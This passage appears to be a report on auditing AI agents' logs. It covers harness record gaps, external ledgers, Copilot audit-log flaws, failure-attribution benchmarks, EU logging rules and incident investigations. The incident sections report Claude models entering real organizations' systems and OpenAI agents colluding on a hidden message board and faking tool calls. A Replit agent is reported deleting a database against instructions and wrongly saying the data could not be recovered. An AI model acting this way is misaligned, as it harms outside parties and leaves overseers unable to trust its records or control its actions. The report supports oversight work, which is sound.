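Dai and colleagues audited sixteen frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, to see how common these problems are in practice. In all sixteen, only the harness wrote to the record. Thirteen kept no lasting audit log that would meet even a partial standard. The other three kept an append-only log, and one of these frameworks protected its log with a checksum it computed itself.

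A language model made these judgements from the source code and had to cite a file and line for each. A model from a second vendor agreed on 15 of the 16 and gave partial credit on the other. No person re-checked this property, and the audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

Dai and colleagues tested what a seal adds by giving the coding agent aider a hash chain over its own record and then making it record its runs falsely. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, 14 in which aider omitted the model's reply and 14 in which it added an invented statement that every test had passed.

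Records also lost content when nobody had interfered with them. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several in one reply, or a call with an invalid argument, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. The records of 19 of 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5 were missing tool calls.

The harness didn't run the refused calls, so these gaps hide only attempts that had no effect. Those attempts still matter for some claims. If a model asked in one reply to delete a folder and email a file, and after the refusal asked only to send the email, the record would contain no sign of the attempted deletion. Most harnesses kept better records. Across 365 unaltered records, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

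### Whether a careful reader notices

Dai and colleagues tested whether an experienced reader could tell when a record is wrong, using records of coding tasks from five harnesses. A script made one change to each of 115 records by removing an entry, rewriting one (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one) or inventing one. They refined the script until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, could no longer pick out the altered one significantly more often than by chance.

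Three models and a panel of people then read the altered and original copies separately:

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Original copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but mainly because it was suspicious of so many records. The people caught the fewest.

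Missing entries were especially hard to notice. Dai and colleagues also asked two of the models whether records from the aider experiment were faithful. Claude flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged more of the faithful records (11 of 14) than of the incomplete ones (8 of 14).

Claude did much better on the invented statement about the tests, flagging all 14 records that contained it. None of those records had test output to support the statement. DeepSeek flagged 11 of the 14, no more than it had flagged among the honest records. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented statement as the agent's own report in all 14 cases, so an investigator would have to suspect the record first and ask about it.

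With the record, the models correctly named the fault in the code in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% from the final code alone. But they overestimated how much of their evidence rested on something other than the agent's own words. Claude classed 87% of the passages it cited this way, while the true share was 69%. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. Even the true shares are generous, because they count tool output that the harness itself had filed.

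Newer models will probably read more carefully. They still can't find an omission that leaves no trace in the record.

### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues then added a second ledger, written from outside the harness. A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so they recorded both. A logging proxy stored every request to the model and every reply, and another recorder noted each process that started and each file that changed. This ledger had its own hash chain, with timestamps from a public service.

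Software compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. It splits each into small units, such as one piece of model text or the arguments of one tool call, and looks for exact matches:

| Ledger | Harness record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model asks to run the tests | The same | Match |
| Model asks to delete `config.old` | No entry | Omission |
| No entry | Model reports that all tests passed | Invented entry |

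The check detects a rewritten entry because the new text has no match in the ledger. The check's two directions serve the same purposes as an accountant's tests for completeness and occurrence. Each record format needs its own short set of rules for splitting the file, plus exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error message.

The comparison found most alterations in records it had never been tried on:

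| Runs | Omissions found | Rewrites found | Inventions found | Total | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with later exemptions |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The 37 false alarms in the earlier test mostly had a harmless cause. A harness often records the output of a run's last tool call but never sends it to the model, so the output is missing from the ledger's copy of the model traffic. Dai and colleagues already had an exemption for this in one format and extended it to two others. With all the exemptions in place, one false alarm remained, but that figure is too favourable because they wrote some of the exemptions after reading the records.

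The researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first GPT-5.5 run, which makes the second row much better evidence. Zero false alarms in 84 records is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. The rules were also strict enough to flag mismatched records. When the researchers compared each of the 199 unaltered records from both tests with the ledger of a different run, the software flagged all of them.

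The zero covers only the search for added or changed text. The search for omissions correctly flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from them. An auditor would have to investigate each of those.

In these runs, the ledger needed to hold only 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked. As built, it took up 2.78 times as much space as those records, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the system kept each version.

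### What the ledger missed

The comparison can't check the prompts that a harness writes, because nothing outside the harness records how it composes them. It also has little to check a run's final tool output against. The model never receives that output, so the ledger has only the process's exit code, a number that usually indicates success or failure. One of the two missed alterations in the GPT-5.5 runs was a rewrite of final tool output.

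A harness could give false results to the model as well as the auditor. Dai and colleagues built one that changed a failed test into a passed one before the result reached the model or the record. The false result then entered the ledger's copy of the model traffic. The process recorder still had the true exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide and raised no alarm in 14 runs without tampering. Without that second recording point, both accounts would have agreed on the false result.

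A model that knew the rules tried to write false entries that would pass the checks. It found one weakness, which a small change then fixed.

These results come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the researchers chose the kinds of alteration. Matching will probably be harder for business agents whose actions pass through many outside services. When models were given the ledger to read, they named the fault about as often as before in the main runs and slightly less often in the GPT-5.5 runs. To find omissions and inventions, a firm should run the mechanical comparison and have people investigate the mismatches.

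### A gap in the Microsoft 365 Copilot log

Commercial products can have gaps like SWE-agent's. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a firm's files for its users, normally records each file it uses in an audit log. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio asked Copilot to summarize a file without linking to the file. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Copilot provided the summary, but the log did not show that it had opened the file.

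Accounts differ on what was missing. Pistachio describes the log as empty, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an audit event that lacked the file's name. Either way, a search of the log for that file would not have found the access.

Nobody had tampered with the log, so a hash chain over it would have verified. There was also no obvious second entry to compare it with because, as Pistachio notes, when Copilot reads a file for a user, it produces a Copilot record by design instead of the ordinary entry for a user opening a file. An employee planning to leave with confidential documents could have used this gap to read them without leaving the usual trail. It could also happen by accident, as Korman found while trying to trigger log entries for a different purpose.

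Korman reported the gap on 4 July. By his account, Microsoft rated it "important" and said a full fix would arrive on 17 August. Microsoft declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw, first because customers didn't need to do anything and later because the flaw wasn't "critical". On 14 August, it told him it had no plans to inform customers.

The gap may have existed for at least a year. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, founder of an AI start-up, described the logging errors at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros made a similar request and found the files listed in the audit record. The fix didn't add the missing records of earlier accesses, and a firm that wasn't told about the gap might still treat its old logs as complete.

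Copilot Studio, a related Microsoft tool for building agents, had a similar problem. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes tests in which four kinds of administrative change produced no log entry, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. One of these changes removed an agent's sign-in requirement, and another switched off the logging of its conversations. Microsoft fixed all four gaps by October 2025, but in later tests the log entries for two of the changes were again missing some or all of the time. Microsoft's engineers said they couldn't reproduce this.

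Datadog Security Labs and Korman both found the gaps by performing known actions and looking for the matching entries. Any firm can do the same with its own agents, for example by having the document agent send ten test emails of different kinds and checking that ten entries appear. This test can reveal a gap but can't rule out others. Because two faults returned, it is probably worth repeating the test after every update.

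### Where an independent record can come from

For continuous coverage, a firm needs a second writer. Zhao and colleagues suggest naming one for every class of consequential action and comparing its record with the agent's log routinely. The candidates differ in what they can be complete for:

| Writer | Can be complete for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Every call that has to pass through it | Local tools, and any route around it |
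| Target system | Every change to that system, whatever route the agent took | Attempts that never reached it |
| Model provider | Every request to that provider and every reply | Actions taken without a model call, and other providers' models |
| Recorder outside the harness | Processes and file changes on that machine | Effects on other systems |

A gateway's log is complete only if the agent can't make outside connections any other way. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues enforced this by confining each run to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded. A firm that only asks its developers to use the gateway has much weaker evidence that its log is complete.

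A target system's records don't depend on how the agent reached it. A bank statement includes a payment whether the agent made it through the approved tool, a script it wrote itself or a stolen password. This makes the statement especially useful for finding payments missing from the agent's logs, although it may not show which program ordered a payment if several share an account.

### When the operator controls every record

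A record from a second writer adds little if the same people can change both records. In the system that Dai and colleagues built, the program that writes the ledger can add rows but not alter them. However, the operator owns the database and can remove that restriction. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the ledger is only a consistency check unless there is a copy outside the operator's control.

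Whether a record counts as independent also depends on whose claim the auditor is checking. Zhao and colleagues treat the mail gateway as independent because another team runs it and the agent's team can't change its log. That is reasonable if the firm's management is checking the agent's team. But if a client is in dispute with the firm, the audited party is the whole firm, including the people who run the gateway. The firm could have left an email out of both logs, so by Corollary 1 the two together can't support the claim. An outside checkpoint would stop the firm from rewriting the logs later, but not from omitting the email.

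The model provider may have its own copies of the model calls, which the firm can't change. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the GPT-5.5 runs and repeated both comparisons using them instead of the ledger. The findings were the same for all 84 runs. For the March emails, the provider's copies could show a request to send an email that is missing from the agent log, but not whether the email was sent.

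A client could also ask outside counsel which emails arrived. Counsel's mail server can confirm deliveries to counsel but has no record of an email to `press@example.net`, and the client can't question recipients it doesn't know about. If the firm rents its mail service from another company, that company's delivery log is better evidence because it covers every recipient the service delivered to. The firm's administrators must not be able to edit the log, and given the Copilot case, an auditor should test it with known emails before relying on it.

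## How records are turned into verdicts, in tests and in real incidents

An auditor with complete, unaltered logs still has to decide what they show. There are four main ways to do this, and each suits some meanings of "correct" better than others:

| Method | What it tests best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules over the trace | Whether the agent kept the rules and had authorization | Anything that no recorded field expresses |
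| Comparison with a model of the allowed process | Whether the agent followed the procedure | Wrong content in the right order |
| Comparison of the final state with the required one | Whether the result was right | How the agent got there |
| Reading by a person or a language model | Rules about meaning, and the causes of a failure | Whatever the reader overlooks |

### Rules, process models and final states

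Matching the March emails to the grant log applies a fixed rule. Such rules give the same answer every time and can cover every run, but they can only compare recorded values. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) gives examples from software development. A program can check whether a record names an owner, whether the model was on an approved list, and whether a person's review is on file, but it can't determine whether a code change met a requirement written in ordinary prose.

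Missing values also cause false alarms. In the replay experiment that Shah and Kathrotia describe, the logs lacked approvals and timestamps. General rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

Rules that search free text can also miss cases that are worded differently. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a set of security tests in which agents did worse than expected. A few transcripts suggested that the agents were refusing to carry out some steps. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found some refusals, but reading the transcripts revealed others that contained none of these words.

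*Conformance checking* compares the logged steps with a model of the permitted process. Analysts have long used it on business workflows. Suppose the law firm requires the document agent to read the folder, summarize it, check for conflicts of interest, get approval and then send the email. The checker lines up the procedure and the log as closely as it can:

```
procedure   read   summarize   conflict check   approval   send
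log         read   summarize   -                approval   send
```

There is one mismatch. A common score, called fitness, divides the mismatches by the number there would be if nothing lined up, which is all five steps of the procedure plus all four log entries:

`fitness = 1 − 1/(5 + 4) ≈ 0.89`

The score would also be 0.89 if the approval were missing instead of the conflict check, so an auditor has to look at which step is absent. The agent may have done the check without the harness logging it. A run in which Alvarez approved one recipient and the agent emailed another would score a perfect 1, unless the model of the process covers the recipient.

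Conformance checking is easy to apply to an automated workflow, because its code fixes the order of the steps. An agent may be able to reach the same result in many acceptable ways, so the firm can model only the constraints it cares about, such as "approval comes before sending". The firm could also compare the run with the agent's own plan, but an agent that followed a bad plan exactly would pass. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of about 10,000 runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than having no plan.

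A check of the final state covers the result, such as whether the right booking is in the database or whether outside counsel has an accurate summary, but not the steps the agent took to reach it. Many benchmarks use this kind of check to determine whether an agent succeeded. Such a check can't detect a skipped approval, or a confidential file that the agent read without permission, since reading leaves the file unchanged.

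### How well readers find the step that went wrong

The remaining method is to have a person or, increasingly for long traces, a language model read the trace. The best-known test of this method is Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. People marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the test and reported that its best method found the exact step in only 14.2% of cases.

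Scores have risen a lot since then. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, gave 126 of the runs to eleven language models:

| Reader | Exact step found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.9% |
| Best method that used only the structure of the run | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, in repeated runs | 45.2% to 50.0% |

Even the newest models tested therefore miss the decisive step about half the time. Part of the improvement over 2025 may come from the choice of runs. *CatchBench* uses only runs by agent teams that an algorithm put together, and leaves out 58 runs by teams that people built by hand. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested seven models on both groups and accepted any answer up to three steps before the marked one. Accuracy was 54% to 74% on runs by the algorithm-generated teams and 21% to 33% on runs by the hand-built teams.

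In *DeFA* (2026), models that read the Who&When runs one step at a time found the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases, but came within three steps in about 60%. An approximate location can still be useful, because an investigator could start there and read the surrounding entries.

Results on TRAIL, a set of real agent traces in which people marked the errors, are worse. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gave GPT-4o the name, status and attributes of each step in 143 of these traces, which average about 32 steps. GPT-4o came within two steps of the marked error in 18% of the traces and never found the exact step. A current model would probably do better. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) found that TRAIL's annotators were inconsistent about whether to mark an error at the tool call or at the model's output, and that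 some of their explanations contradicted the text they had marked.

Newer datasets avoid this problem by creating the errors deliberately. For Who&When Pro, researchers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only those that then failed. According to *ReCast* (2026), this produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. Large collections can also be used to train specialized readers. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes one of these, AgenTracer, a small open model trained on about 2,500 failed runs with marked errors. Inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so a reader that scores well on them may not do as well on real failures.

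*TrajAudit* (2026), a method for diagnosing coding agents, located 54% to 57% of the errors that occurred in the middle of a run but only 19% to 26% of those in the first fifth. When a run goes wrong at the start, it contains little correct behaviour to compare later steps with. If the document agent opens the wrong client's folder in its first step, every later step may look consistent.

Models are also less accurate at tracing a data error when its source is further away, as *DataTrace* (2026) found. GPT-5 found the source in 88% of cases when it was one link away and 67% when it was three links away, while GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 38% to 6%. Weaker models typically stopped about one link short. GPT-5-mini declined to name a cause in 60% of cases, but it was right 88% of the time when it did name one. For an audit, this is better than always naming a cause, because an auditor can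 accept "undecidable" as a verdict but not a wrong accusation.

Recording more detail might improve verdicts more than finding better ways to read the logs. *AgentTrace* (2026) builds a graph of causes from the logs and found the root cause in 94.9% of 550 test scenarios, while GPT-4 found it in 68.5% by reading the trace. Random guessing succeeded 9.1% of the time, so there were only about eleven candidates per scenario. In *CatchBench*, structural methods did far worse on natural failures, but those logs didn't record which step had used which output, so the methods had to assume the links. Shah and Kathrotia's own test runs also suggest that these methods might do much better with recorded links.

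### What can be caught before, during and after a run

A low score in these tests could be due to a poor reader or a poor trace. Zhao, Li and colleagues therefore tested what auditors can find at three stages, each with its own data and questions.

Before a run, only the agent's configuration exists. The auditors had to decide whether each of 1,187 configurations gave the agent more permissions than its task needed. Flagging every permission gave an F1 score of 0.601, a set of fixed rules scored 0.654, and a language model did slightly better than the rules. One of the six sources always listed the necessary permission first, so a rule that looked only at the order of the permissions found all 510 excess ones without a false alarm. A perfect score on that source is therefore not evidence of an auditor's skill.

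One test measured how well detectors could predict failure from the steps so far in a run. The score was the chance that a detector rates a random failed run as more likely to fail than a random successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. On 376 coding runs, a detector that used the links between steps scored 0.742 after a quarter of the run. A flexible formula based only on the run's size scored higher, at 0.794, because the failed runs in this collection were shorter. A live monitor couldn't easily use run size this way, since it doesn't know when a quarter of the run has passed.

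For 660 runs with simulated airline and shop customers, no detector reached a score of 0.70 at any point, and the best score with the complete trace was 0.665. These detectors used features such as length and the connections between steps, and did not compare the agent's actions with a policy. These results suggest that failed customer service runs often have much the same structure as successful ones, so an auditor has to examine what the agent did.

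### Whether the evidence is enough for a verdict

Before judging a run, an auditor should check whether the records contain enough evidence to do so. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tested simple methods for this check on 64 artificial cases covering eight kinds of record, such as provenance graphs, signed permissions and logs from tool firewalls. For each kind, one case was complete and seven had a defect, such as a missing policy, a missing approval chain or conflicting identities.

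Solozobov first tried a rule that accepts the evidence whenever a trace exists. It accepted 56 of the 64 cases, and 48 of these lacked something necessary. A rule that required a signed or hash-chained ledger accepted 40, 32 of them wrongly. Both rules accepted every case with a missing policy, although an auditor could not have checked compliance without the policy.

Stricter methods made no such mistakes. One used a separate validator for each kind of record, and another checked eight properties, including who acted, on whose authority and under which policy. The second method was still right about individual properties only 56% of the time, and only 25% of the time about what the agent had requested, been allowed to do or carried out. It could detect that a record was insufficient but often couldn't identify what was missing, which an auditor needs to know to ask for the right log.

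The cases can't show how often real records are insufficient, because Solozobov used rules to generate both the defects and the correct answers. The simple validators also matched the more detailed method in deciding which cases were sufficient, but that may not hold for real logs, where a well-formed record can easily lack an essential field.

### The Claude incidents in cybersecurity tests

The most detailed public investigation of this kind so far is reported in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations. The tests asked the models to retrieve a hidden piece of information from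 a fictional company. The prompt stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

Complete logs are of little use until someone has a reason to search them. The transcripts had existed since the events, the earliest of these three in April, but nobody was monitoring them live. Anthropic managed to reach two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

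Anthropic's fuller assessment in September describes a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first, AI-assisted search had overlooked. Staff found it while collecting material for METR, the non-profit evaluator, which is to investigate independently. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. Software first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, that contained signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude then read those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

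Finding all four is encouraging but not strong evidence that none remain. If a search detects each incident independently with probability *p*, it finds four out of four with probability *p*⁴. This is at least 5% for any detection rate above:

`p = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47`

A search that misses about half of all incidents could therefore have produced this result. The first stage would also miss any incident that left none of the signs it looked for.

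The transcripts were enough to establish what the models had done. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The transcripts would contradict a claim that "the models contacted no outside systems." It is harder to judge whether the models stayed within their instructions, because the prompts never listed which systems were in scope. More logging wouldn't have helped, because there was no clear policy to check the logs against.

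Anthropic's first explanation of why the models acted this way didn't hold up. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. It had since tested those statements in several ways:

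- Separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool result from the incident on its own. They judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model in the incident had clearly done so for about 1%.
- Researchers edited the transcript to make the internet look more real and let the model continue. At one point, this raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went on with its actions about as often as before.
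- They added a reminder to stay within the task. The model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, and 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. The experiments support this better than the written reasoning alone could, but the edited runs started partway through the incident, so the model may merely have continued what was already in its context. Language models also graded most of the answers, and people couldn't check them all.

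Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training, and its tools for examining the model's internal state gave only weak evidence about whether the stated belief was genuine. The incident also exposed a risk in using models to judge transcripts. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

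### Two cases with weaker records

In the OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's search, the transcripts themselves were unreliable. Models under test reached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR spent six days investigating at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board. About 700 had taken part in the attack.

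The messages helped establish how many agents were involved, which no single agent's transcript could have shown. But Kainan and Hershman report that METR also found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This casts doubt on the assumption that the audited party may omit actions from its log but never invents them. If agents can put false tool calls into a transcript, an auditor has to confirm even an apparent violation with records from the tool or the target system. METR's explanation of the motive, that the agents wanted to find out how the test's scoring worked, is also a reconstruction.

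In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent on the Replit platform had deleted his company's production database, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent told him the data couldn't be restored, but a rollback restored it. The public account comes mainly from Lemkin's posts and brief statements by Replit.

His conversation with the agent could show what he had told it to do, and the state of the database could show that the data had been deleted. The successful rollback disproved what the agent had told him about recovery. These records don't explain why the agent deleted the data. The agent gave an explanation when asked, but it generated that explanation after the event. An investigator would need a snapshot of the agent's context at the time of the deletion to find out whether it still contained the instruction.

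### What investigators need

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the information that would help to explain such incidents. They look for causes in the system (such as its training or standing instructions), in the circumstances (such as a malicious web page) and in the agent's handling of the task (such as overlooking a warning). They group the necessary information into three categories, which correspond to the following in the Claude incidents:

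| Information | Examples from the list | Role in the Claude incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, outside content, reasoning, actions, timestamps | Showed what the models did and which evidence they had |
| System documentation and access | Exact version, change logs, access to the model | Allowed the experiments with edited transcripts |
| Tool information | Permissions, errors, state before and after use | Covers the open internet connection, which contradicted the prompt |

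Anthropic could use all three because it was investigating its own models, but outsiders usually have much less. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a malicious email could make the assistant reveal private data. Public reports described the flaw, but not the details needed to tell whether Copilot had mistaken the email's hidden instructions for the user's or had recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. Investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's reasoning and documentation of its defences. They would also need a record of what Microsoft changed to check whether its fix was adequate.

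The list relies mainly on records that developers and deployers keep themselves. Those records are enough to find the cause of a failure when the developers and deployers cooperate and their logs are accurate. In a dispute, or when transcripts contain faked tool calls, an investigator would also need an independent record of the same actions. To judge whether the actions were allowed, the investigator would also need the policy and the approvals. Anthropic had complete transcripts, but nobody had written a list of permitted targets to compare them with.

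## What rules require to be kept, and the limits set by privacy and cost

Anthropic could find the January incident months later because it had kept the transcripts. Whether a firm must legally keep such records depends mainly on the job its agent does.

The EU AI Act requires logs from "high-risk" AI systems. A system is normally high-risk if it is used for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, or is part of certain regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The law firm's document agent probably falls outside both lists.

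The main rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 12*, is that a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring in use. The provider puts the system on the market under its own name, and the deployer uses it. Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty.

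Both duties apply only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the retention period. The duties also cover only logs that the high-risk system generates automatically, so a mail gateway's log seems to fall outside them. An auditor may still need that log to find emails missing from the agent's own log.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Its stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply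 by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Operators often replace an agent's model or rewrite its instructions, so whether an agent stays exempt will depend on which changes count as significant.

The same regulation lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, order companies under its supervision to keep any data it considers necessary for checking compliance. The Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, so such an order could apply to agents sold by the large model developers. Any company that could receive an order needs a way to pause its deletion schedule.

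### What Article 12 leaves open

Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, so it sets none for agents that send emails or pay bills. The biometric logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

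Zhao and colleagues object that the article requires recording but doesn't specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them. A provider could arguably comply with a log of start times, errors and version changes, which wouldn't show who received an email. Even a log that listed every recipient could come entirely from the harness, and by Corollary 1 such a log couldn't support a claim that a person approved every email.

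The gaps in Article 12 are partly defensible, because one article that covers both medical devices and hiring software can hardly list the right fields for each. It is also mainly about monitoring a product's risks, not settling disputes over single actions. The EU leaves much of the detail to technical standards, so the gaps matter most if the standards have them too.

### The draft standards

Two of the relevant drafts are about logging. Two others, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cover documentation and evaluation. Zhao and colleagues recorded their status in September 2026:

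| Draft | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging by AI systems | Final draft, at stage 50.20 since 28 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging under the EU AI Act | "Under Approval" on 29 September 2026 |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Public documentation of datasets and models | Initial public draft, July 2026 |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Evaluation of AI systems | Initial public draft, August 2026 |

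The European draft could carry the most legal weight. If the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that products that follow it meet the corresponding legal requirements. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the first AI Act standard cited there was EN 18286:2026, in October 2026, but it covers quality management.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of the international logging standard, requires organizations to choose which events to log based on risk. They must justify their criteria in the technical documentation, explain any limits they set for privacy or storage, and specify how to handle failures such as a full log. An auditor could then check whether an entry was missing because of a fault or a decision.

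The fields the draft requires in each log are less helpful. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarizes them as mostly error codes, severity levels, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps, along with timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. A log with only these fields could miss the document agent's mistake of emailing opposing counsel, because no component reported an error. Organizations may also log inputs, outputs and decisions, and may use a logger outside the AI system. The final text may differ.

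CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the European draft, comes closer to what an auditor needs. It interprets "traceability" in Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the system's logs how it was functioning, well enough to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Someone can check this, but it doesn't establish that every email had a grant, and it relies on logs that the system itself generates.

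When a harm would be irreversible, the draft also requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Six months may therefore be too short for an agent that could email someone's medical history to the wrong person, because the disclosure can't be undone. The draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". A vendor that relies only on a hash chain couldn't claim integrity under that definition, because the chain may be missing entries.

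Outsiders can't easily check these drafts. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the European framework, costs at least €90.50, and Zhao and colleagues hadn't been able to read either logging standard. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

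The NIST drafts would add little to an agent's logs. AI 300-1 provides templates for "only documentation of AI datasets and models" and leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no field for an approval step. AI 200-2 says that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets". That is a useful caution about test results, but it doesn't help anyone check what an agent did on a given occasion. Zhao and colleagues found no guidance, including the IETF's minimum audit fields, that specifies which records would settle a particular claim.

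### Older rules for financial firms

The AI Act builds on record-keeping duties that financial firms already had. Under Article 26(6), a financial institution that deploys a high-risk system must keep the system's logs as part of the documentation that EU financial services law requires. The institution also meets the Act's duty to monitor the system if it follows its sector's rules on internal governance.

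Under MiFID II, the main EU law on securities trading, investment firms have to keep recorded calls and electronic messages about client orders for five years, or up to seven if a regulator asks. This duty applies whatever software handles the order, so a firm still has to keep the records when an AI agent takes it.

A firm that kept order messages for five years and agent traces for a month could prove that a disputed trade took place, but might not be able to explain why.

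### The case against recording everything

Saving the document agent's every prompt, file and tool result indefinitely to address all these gaps would create a second copy of much of what is in the firm's matter folders, with weaker access rules unless the firm set up new ones. The copy would include details about people who never dealt with the firm, such as witnesses, and might include passwords and API keys from files the agent read. A thief who broke into the store would get all of this at once.

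The approval records raise a privacy problem of their own, because timing every click on "Approve" means monitoring Alvarez all day.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose and to delete it when they no longer need it. The 2026 amendments confirm that the GDPR still applies to personal data in records kept under the AI Act. The data protection blog datenschutz-notizen calls the six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. That minimum gives a firm with a high-risk system a reason to keep the required logs for six months, but the firm needs a separate justification to keep full prompts for five years.

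Deletion can conflict with tamper protection. If a prompt is part of an entry in a hash chain, nobody can recompute that entry's hash after the firm deletes the prompt. If the firm instead puts only the prompt's hash in the chain and stores the text elsewhere, it can delete the text and the chain remains valid.

### What the storage would cost

Cost is a weaker objection than privacy, at least for text. Suppose the document agent completes 10,000 runs a month. Each run has 20 model calls, every call adds 5,000 tokens to the context, and a token takes up four bytes. The first call then sends 5,000 tokens and the last sends 100,000. If the firm saves the complete context of every call, one run takes up:

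`5,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 20) × 4 bytes = 4.2 MB`

| What the firm saves | Per run | Per month | Held at any time, with six months' retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete context of every call | 4.2 MB | 42 GB | 252 GB |
| Only the text that each call adds | 0.4 MB | 4 GB | 24 GB |
| One small record per call, with no prompt text | 10 KB | 0.1 GB | 0.6 GB |

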